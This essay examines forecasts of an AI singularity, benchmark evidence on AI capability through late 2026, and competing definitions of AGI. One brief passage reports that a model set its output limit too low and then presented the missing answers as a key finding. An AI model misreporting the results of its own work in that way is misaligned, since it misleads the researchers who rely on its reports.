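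Kendiukhov's own model shows how much a computed date can depend on one guess. He uses processor speed to represent the level of AI, assumes that it doubles every 18 months, and supposes that human intelligence is 100 times ahead. In the model, machines catch up in ten years. They then take over improving themselves, which raises p from 1 to 2, and their level becomes infinite 2.2 years later, in 2032 if the count starts from 2020.

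The factor of 100 comes from comparing a supercomputer with the median estimate of the brain's processing speed. The estimates Kendiukhov cites range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, and each factor of ten moves the date by five years. On the same assumptions, the date when machines catch up could be anywhere from about 2002 to about 2060. He presents the calculation only as an illustration. He adds that one can't infer p after the takeover from an exponential trend before it, because until then the engineers are people, whose intelligence stays the same.

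### The population singularity of November 2026

The best-known forecast of a finite-time singularity came due three weeks ago. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them to the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

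where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population becomes infinite. In terms of the growth equation, p is about 2.

They expected p to be above 1 because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect itself better and grow faster. Most other animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their population growth. The researchers calculated that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years using the population estimates of his time.

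The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. This margin was too narrow, because it assumed the formula was right. In *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, readers can move doomsday to around 2100 and raise the exponent to 1.17, which also fits the data reasonably well.

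The formula gives 2.8 billion people for the middle of 1960. The true figure was about 3 billion, so the error was about as large as the typical error in the original fit. The formula gives 131 billion for the middle of 2025, about 16 times the UN's projection of 8.23 billion for that date, reported by StatisticsTimes (2025). According to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), the formula implies that the population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

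The formula still seemed to work long after the process it described had changed. StatisticsTimes reports that population growth peaked at 2.28% a year in 1963 and gives a rate of 0.84% for 2025. But the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was larger than the formula predicted.

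The growth rates explain the delay. In 1963 the formula implied growth of only 1.55%, well below the real rate, so the population got ahead of the formula's predictions and stayed ahead for decades. Someone checking only the number of people would have kept confirming the formula for thirty years, but checking the growth rate would have given a warning much sooner. By 1983 the formula implied growth as fast as the real peak rate, although actual growth had been slowing for twenty years. A test for a singularity should therefore track whether the growth rate is still rising, rather than how well a curve fits the level.

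Cohen explains the failure by saying that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The formula did leave this out, but the paper ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, which would have required cutting the birth rate by about half. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected something to stop the growth. The UN (2024) now expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

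So a formula that described two thousand years of history, and had a plausible mechanism behind it, did not predict that the feedback would stop. The same seems to have happened with American patents. In the data that Bellina and colleagues analyse, the number of patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and then grew exponentially.

Bellina and colleagues also discuss lists of milestones in the history of the universe, from the origin of the Milky Way to the emergence of democracy. The gaps between milestones shrink over time, and formulas fitted to two such lists become infinite in 2027 and 2029. These dates are even less trustworthy than von Foerster's. People remember more about the recent past, so the gaps would probably shrink towards the present no matter when someone wrote the list.

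### Three kinds of test

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of an approaching singularity in ordinary economic statistics. In his version of the singularity, computers and software become such good substitutes for workers that economic growth keeps accelerating. If this were about to happen, productivity and wages should already be growing faster and faster. A rising share of national income should be going to the owners of capital, and computers and software should make up a rising share of that capital. Consumers should also be spending more of their money on the products that improve fastest.

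Nordhaus found most of these signs missing and concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity and wages were not accelerating, and consumers were not shifting their spending in the way the theory required. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away if the trends continued.

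Nordhaus doesn't distinguish growth that becomes infinite at a date from growth that merely gets much faster. This is a strength, since only the second can happen, although Kendiukhov criticizes him for it. A better objection is that the tests would detect a singularity late, because a laboratory could be in the middle of an intelligence explosion before other companies had bought anything it produced. Some of the tests could also give false alarms, because capital's share of income can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition between firms.

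Another approach is to estimate p directly. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose measuring capability and its speed of growth repeatedly, plotting the logarithm of the speed against the logarithm of capability, and finding the slope, which is p, over a moving window of time. If p is above 1 by more than the margin of error, and electricity, memory and data connections aren't holding progress back, they count this as evidence for a singularity and calculate the latest date by which it would arrive. They don't apply the test to any real data.

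The test could detect a strong explosion but would probably miss a mild one, because that would take a lot of data. As an example with invented but reasonable numbers, suppose that noise gives the logarithm of speed a standard deviation of 0.3, that the logarithm of capability has a standard deviation of 0.5 within the window, and that the true p is 1.1. By the sample-size formula, researchers would need about 220 independent measurements to have an 80% chance of detecting that p is above 1, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At one measurement a month, that would take more than eighteen years. If p were 1.5, they would need only nine measurements.

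Jafari and colleagues also use the test to rule out a singularity. They consider its absence certified if the data don't show that p is above 1 and an upper limit on growth estimated from the data passes a version of Ord's integral condition. This standard is too generous, because with few measurements the test will usually miss a p above 1. The integral also runs to infinity, so whether it is finite depends on levels of capability that nobody has observed. Ord argues that, for this reason, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity unless one already knows the form of the equation. He still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence of a singularity.

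The remaining test concerns AI research itself, and asks whether the returns to research on AI software outpace its rising difficulty. Ord explains it with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the researchers are people and their number is fixed, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential.

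Now suppose AI does all the research. With a fixed amount of computing power, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation makes the exponent on A 1 + λ − β, which is the p of the simple growth equation. It is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, p is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before, and if the first takes a year, infinitely many would be complete in under eight years. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so progress slows. A modest error in either exponent would be enough to turn one case into the other.

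This test is the most relevant of the three to Good's idea of machines designing better machines, and it could give a result before any economic effects appeared. But λ and β are hard to estimate separately because AI companies have increased their staff, computing power and software efficiency all at once. The equation also describes only an efficiency explosion. An AI that ran a thousand times more efficiently could still be unable to do things that no earlier AI could do.

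### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show

American economic statistics show no shift to much faster growth. Axios reported in November 2026 that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, which is fast for a rich country but far below 20%. Much of the growth attributable to AI comes from building data centres rather than from using AI. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that this construction had so far raised GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

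The figures support Nordhaus. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, and growth had been at least that fast for most of the past two years. Productivity is growing at a respectable rate but not accelerating, so his most important test is still negative.

The test based on capital's share of income looks more positive than it did in 2015. *International Business Times* reported in December that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Nordhaus's theory predicts a falling share for workers, but it also predicts that wages should be growing faster and faster as machines make the economy richer. If productivity isn't accelerating, the falling share could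 have many other causes.

Evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is weak. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools they used are long out of date, and today's models do far more of the work, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust estimates based on researchers' own sense of how much faster they are.

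Forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress at programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them. The experts' forecast was too low, but with so few problems, the result is weak evidence about whether progress was speeding up.

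Even a precise figure for the speed-up would not show whether there will be a singularity. If AI made every stage of research ten times faster, k would be ten times larger, but p would be the same. Ord considers such a speed-up dangerous in itself, but it would lead to a singularity only if further gains in AI kept increasing it. Researchers therefore need to know how the speed-up changes from one generation of models to the next.

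The best single measure of capability over time is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was ahead of that trend and beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. This could be the start of an acceleration or just an unusually good release, and it will take several more models to tell which.

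### Do faster gains count if the scale is invented?

Capability has no known natural unit. Epoch's index works like a chess rating, in that each point multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by roughly the same factor. If the index rises by a steady 14 points a year, p is 0 when researchers measure the index, which grows linearly, and 1 when they measure the odds, which grow exponentially.

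Moving the zero of the scale can distort p even more. If a quantity grows exponentially from 1, p is 1. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the machines, but the slope that Jafari and colleagues propose to measure becomes 101 at the start, and is still 11 when the original quantity has grown tenfold. Contrary to their claim, p can change when the benchmarks are reweighted or rescaled. Since the Epoch index has no natural zero, a p calculated from its raw scores would mean very little.

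Ord shows that the existence of a singularity depends less on the choice of scale than the speed of growth does. If A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. But a limited set of measurements can't establish whether growth will become infinite.

It also fails for scales with a maximum. Suppose researchers measure how long an AI can work on a set of tasks, on average, before it makes a mistake. As the AI approaches perfect reliability at those tasks, this measure goes to infinity, while the percentage of correct answers approaches 100. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI can complete, has a similar problem, because it could become infinite for an AI that still lacked abilities the tasks didn't require.

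Some observations hold whatever scale the index uses. A gradual upward bend can disappear on a logarithmic scale, but a sudden break in the trend will be visible on any smooth scale, so a sharp and lasting change in the pace of gains would be evidence that something had happened. Comparisons of time are more reliable still, because they don't depend on the numbers assigned to levels of performance. If a company needs three months to get from one fixed level to another, and would have needed twelve without AI, then AI has made that progress four times faster. Finding out how long it would have taken without AI is hard, and would require a company to have some of its researchers work without it.

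## Tasks on which machines beat people, and general capability

Capability has no natural unit, so people often count the tasks on which machines beat people instead. They argue that machines already win at chess, Go and a good deal of mathematics, and so will soon beat people at everything. This argument was weak for most of its history, because each win came from a separate machine that could do nothing else, but the models of 2026 make it harder to dismiss.

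### Chess, Go and an amateur's trick

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half games to two and a half. It examined about 200 million positions a second, using chips IBM designed for chess. Go has too many possible moves for that method to work well, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games and then had it play against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

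Before these matches, it was reasonable to think that winning them would take general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue played chess but could not hold a conversation. Hofstadter has since argued, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" whenever a machine crosses it, to keep humanity special. There is some truth in this, but people also had a good reason to redraw it in 1997, because they had just learned that a machine could play superb chess without the other abilities that chess players have.

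A superhuman program can also have odd weaknesses in the game it plays. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go well above the level of any human. The attacking program was so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method, and the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that he had used it to win 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

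A human professional who lost twice in this way would start watching for rings of stones. KataGo kept losing because it did not learn from one game to the next. Its developers can retrain it, but Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and newly trained attackers defeated all of them.

### Proofs from general-purpose models

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. An early report by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), attributed the proof to Anthropic's Claude and said it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic also announced a Lean proof that VP ≠ VNP and credited it to a Claude model. VP versus VNP is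 the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the best-known open question in theoretical computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

OpenAI's models have comparable results. In September, about 10,000 of the company's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. It takes time proportional to the network's size and doesn't rely on chance, and computer scientists had been looking for such a method for decades. According to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the three wrote that the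 main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results make it harder to divide AI systems into narrow and general. Language models were already too versatile to count as narrow, and now they also have the kind of superhuman results that used to come only from narrow systems. The strengths of OpenAI's models also go beyond mathematics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that GPT-6.2 helped to design 322 proteins that a laboratory then made and tested, and that 35 of them attached to their targets. When a single family of models does well in several fields, that is at least the right kind of evidence for generality, which the success of separate chess and Go programs was not.

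In all these fields, though, somebody can check the results. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, about a century for one agent working nonstop. OpenAI could still succeed if nearly all of that work failed, because a computer could recognise a valid proof. Nine in ten of the proteins failed too, which didn't matter because the laboratory could tell which ones had worked. AlphaGo could learn from playing itself because every game of Go has a winner.

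Checking explains only part of the models' success, because Lean can reject a bad proof but can't suggest a good one. Ten thousand agents typing at random would not find a proof, so the models must have some ability to recognize promising approaches, at least in mathematics. It is less clear how much of this ability OpenAI's agents needed for Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

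### Work the same models do badly

Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's work. In the October round of this test, six leading models attempted 11 tasks from the group's ordinary work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context that a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would set for an employee.

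Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six newer models in November. On average, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. No model met the full standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to review their own work would probably not have helped much.

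A piece of work usually has to meet all its requirements at once, so a model that averages 82% can still fail most tasks. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. If the chance for each rises to 95%, it will meet all ten 60% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real requirements vary in difficulty and failures tend to occur together. But they show how a model can do most of a job and still need a person to check all of it, and how models could become good enough at many tasks within a few releases.

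Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) dropped basic chart-making from their test in *We tried to automate Epoch* because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. As recently as February, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho had tried to automate his own job, and the models then available failed every task.

The remaining errors are often errors of judgement. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, whereas a competent researcher would have suspected the setup.

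The TASTE test (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is meant to measure part of this judgement, the sense of which research ideas are worth pursuing. The team collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers which they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the test includes only preferences that they held strongly. The team estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

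The test has only 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's result was barely better than guessing, and the apparent decline since then could be noise. Still, models made no visible progress on this test in the months when they were solving famous problems in mathematics.

Models that disagree with researchers could also be right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) partly tests this. Its team gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models chose much the same problems and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the AI proposals compared worst with the human papers on their chance of success. Ideas that no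 human paper shared were rated lowest, so the models probably weren't finding good directions that researchers had missed. This evidence still depends on experts' opinions of what will work, which are often wrong.

Models did better in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tested 14 of them on choosing between two ways of continuing a research or engineering project. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. This is close to Fable 5's score on TASTE, but the scoring is much stricter. A model gets credit only if it picks the better option whichever one comes first, so random guessing would score about 25%. Models seem to have some research taste, even if they are worse than experts at judging whole proposals.

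They are also inconsistent. Mercor, a company that tests AI agents on office work, gave models four attempts at each task. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all four attempts for 56.3% of tasks (Mercor, 2026). On some tasks, a model found the necessary information in one run and did not look for it in another, which the dental practice would not accept from a stand-in.

### A gap that closed in eight months

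Some gaps between machines and people close very quickly. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests models in small, unfamiliar game-like environments where they must work out what to do. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Live Science reports that the best model scored 30.2% on 24 July. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

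OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already reported a score of 99.9% in September. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, says that this run used an adapter to preserve the model's reasoning from one step to the next. If the November adaptation did the same, much of GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall on the standard setup came from losing access to its earlier reasoning. MindStudio reasonably points out that ordinary products keep this reasoning, so the adapted setup may be closer to how people use the model. But it isn't fair to compare an adapted score with older models' scores on the standard setup, as OpenAI's launch chart did.

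On the standard setup alone, the best score still rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. In March, one could argue that AGI was distant because models couldn't handle unfamiliar games, but by the autumn that argument no longer held. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI is here. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it didn't prove general intelligence.

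Companies may also have improved their models' scores on the test without improving the models' ability to learn by as much. Hong and colleagues compare a model trained towards a benchmark to a pupil whose school teaches to the exam. Once a test is famous, a company can build thousands of similar games for its models to practise on. The best check is to try models on a game that came out recently. Epoch did something close to this with Slay the Spire, a difficult card game that is nearly ten years old, and its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's, which is easier. The top human players win an estimated 85% and 95% respectively. The wins on the sequel show that the models weren't relying only on what they had read about the original, though a sequel isn't entirely new.

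### Is generality more than a list of skills?

If generality is just a long list of skills, AI is acquiring them quickly. ARC-AGI-3 supports this view, as does Slay the Spire, where the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic setting. But the date on which a machine can do everything depends on the slowest skill, and we can't infer that date from rapid progress on many others. Extrapolating from ARC-AGI-3 would put it very soon, while TASTE gives no basis for a date.

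Models with similar benchmark scores can perform differently at work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Either the benchmarks leave out skills that the work requires, or the work requires something besides separate skills, such as noticing which skill a situation calls for.

Alternatively, generality may be a separate ability to learn new things and remember them. On her first morning, the stand-in at the dental practice might know less about booking software than Claude, but after a month she knows which patients are nervous, which supplier makes mistakes and what the dentist means by "soon". A machine with that ability could start out bad at most tasks and still count as general.

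The 2026 evidence on this view is mixed. KataGo couldn't learn from its defeats, but a model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game is learning, at least until the game ends. Keeping what it learns is harder. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. Those results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they may already be out of date. Software can also supply part of the missing memory, as the ARC adapter did for a single game.

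Epoch's test of models on its own work can't show whether they can learn a job, because each model had only one attempt and got no feedback. A new employee's first draft is normally bad too, and a manager then explains what was wrong. A better test would give a model the same job for three months, with feedback, and compare its work in the last week with its work in the first.

Others object to using people as the standard at all. Scientific American points out that human ability is uneven too, since evolution gave people flexible reasoning and "a hard skull that limits the size of our databases". Lee Sedol, the Go champion, could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example. A machine that had to equal the best expert in every field would need a range no person has ever had. Claude Fable 5.2 already knows about more fields than anyone alive. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI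 at work, calls the model "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

This is a good objection to some lists of tasks. The ten tasks Gary Marcus chose with Miles Brundage include writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar and making discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize, and nobody has ever been expected to do both. It is also a reason to ask which people a test compares machines with. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI plans experiments, pays experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, has at least two of them attempt each task, and uses the best attempt as the human standard, so a model could fall short of that standard and still be better than most researchers.

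The objection is much weaker against Epoch's test, which requires work that Epoch's employees already do, and it fails against ARC-AGI-3, because people could solve all of the environments. People's uneven abilities are a reason not to demand that a machine be perfect at everything, but a machine's weakness still matters when it is in a skill that nearly every job requires. Noticing that an experiment has gone wrong is close to being such a skill.

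### How many domains have machines won?

The percentage of domains in which machines beat people depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose one list has five domains: chess, Go, mathematics, programming and nursing. If machines lead in all but nursing, they lead in four out of five, or 80%. A second list combines chess and Go into "board games" and splits nursing into taking blood, lifting patients, calming frightened people and noticing when a patient has got worse. If machines lead in none of these four nursing tasks, the same machines now lead in three domains out of seven, or 43%.

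Benchmark designers also have to choose which kinds of work to include. GDPx, a test of AI agents from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) leave out government, real estate and insurance because they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue elsewhere. They think it is a mistake to choose domains by their share of the economy or from official lists of occupations. This policy is sensible for tracking the best models, but it would make for a bad measure of generality because it excludes work where AI is likely to matter less.

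The level of difficulty matters as much as the choice of domains. The best model scored 12% on GDPx when it came out at the start of November, the same month that a model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The result also depends on how a domain is defined. Treating mathematics and software engineering as one domain, "technical work", would hide the difference that Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 on the one for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

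Counting wins also favours domains that already have tests. Researchers can easily score chess, proofs and code, so these have many benchmarks, but nobody has a good benchmark for noticing that two colleagues have stopped speaking. Wins therefore accumulate fastest in domains where machines are easiest to train, and the remaining domains are likely to be harder. Anyone arguing from the number of wins to general superiority would need to fix the list of domains beforehand, give each one a weight, and show that progress in the slow domains resembles progress in the fast ones. The evidence from research taste suggests that so far it doesn't.

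### Physical work

Whether AGI must be able to do physical work, such as lifting patients, depends on how it is defined. Definitions based on cognitive tasks exclude physical work, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so a system with no body could meet either. A definition that requires machines to do every human job includes nursing, plumbing and cooking, and so requires good robots as well as good software. Anil Seth told Live Science that AI's performance at "doing things in the real world is not great".

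OpenAI's charter, which Scientific American quotes, falls between these. It defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Physical work counts under this definition, but a machine that could do none of it might still qualify if other work made up more than half of the total value. Whether it qualified could then depend on wages. If AI made office work very cheap, physical work would make up a larger share of what people pay for, and the same machine could stop qualifying even though its abilities hadn't changed.

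The line between cognitive and physical work is also less clear than these definitions suggest. GPT-6.2 could help design proteins, but testing them required a laboratory. A model can instruct people to do the physical work, which is enough for many purposes, but the work then goes only as fast as those people do it. Someone who thinks AGI will quickly transform medicine or manufacturing therefore also needs a forecast for laboratories and factories, even if the definition of AGI doesn't mention them.

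## Definitions of AGI that can be tested

To test a machine for AGI, someone has to decide what it must do, how well, compared with which people, and who will judge the result. The most prominent announcements of AGI in 2026 came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who on 3 September presented GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who posted three days later that "AGI has arrived". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither statement specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Researchers and companies have proposed many definitions, which differ enough that the same machine can be AGI under some and far from it under others.

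### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify who would judge whether a system meets this definition. "Most" could refer to occupations, working hours or wages, and "outperform" could mean doing the work better or just more cheaply.

The best systems of late 2026 probably don't meet any of these definitions. No model met Epoch AI's full standard on any task from the group's own work. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that GPT-6 Astra can handle 12-hour tasks alone with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. Few employers would accept even 80%. Huxiu also describes a San Francisco shop run solely by an AI. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000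 in four months.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the contract between the two companies from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI arrived, so the companies needed a more precise definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. According to documents reported in 2024, they agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors could receive.

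An accountant could apply that test, but it doesn't measure intelligence. The iPhone has made billions of dollars and isn't intelligent, while a machine that could do every job might make very little if competitors sold the same thing at cost. Huang's own test has a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reports that in March he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, a definition he didn't mention in September. Whether a company reaches that value depends on investors and rivals as well as on the machine that founded it.

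In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration. The arrangement lasted six months. Under terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder, a site that covers AI, also reports that it is gone.

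So by September Brockman could announce the AGI era without a panel checking the claim or Microsoft losing anything. Huxiu reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of an idea about the company's mission.

### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately on how well they perform and how many things they can do. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each rank can apply to a narrow AI, such as AlphaGo, which is a Virtuoso, or to a general one. A general AI must perform at the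 level of its rank on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that systems from about 2024 were only Emerging AGI on this scale. Today's best models are superhuman in parts of mathematics and arguably Competent on many short tasks, but nobody can say whether they are Competent AGI. The framework doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human standard, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out in 2024. Morris told the magazine that choosing the tasks was still "an active area of research".

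According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the framework classifies systems only as narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality instead. This suits language models better, since these models are neither narrow nor general.

### The ten-ability score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed test. It defines AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on mental tests. The test leaves out physical skills and scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points. A system that scores 100% is AGI.

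| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

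Both models scored zero on the memory tests, which cover things people do without thinking, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or applying a rule they learned earlier in the week. They also scored zero on avoiding made-up answers, which is part of retrieving knowledge.

Anyone may grade a system, so the score has no official judge. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so the current models have no score. GPT-5's result is a poor guide to how they would do. For instance, GPT-5 lost three points on reasoning about new problems, but models have since risen from near zero to high scores on unfamiliar games.

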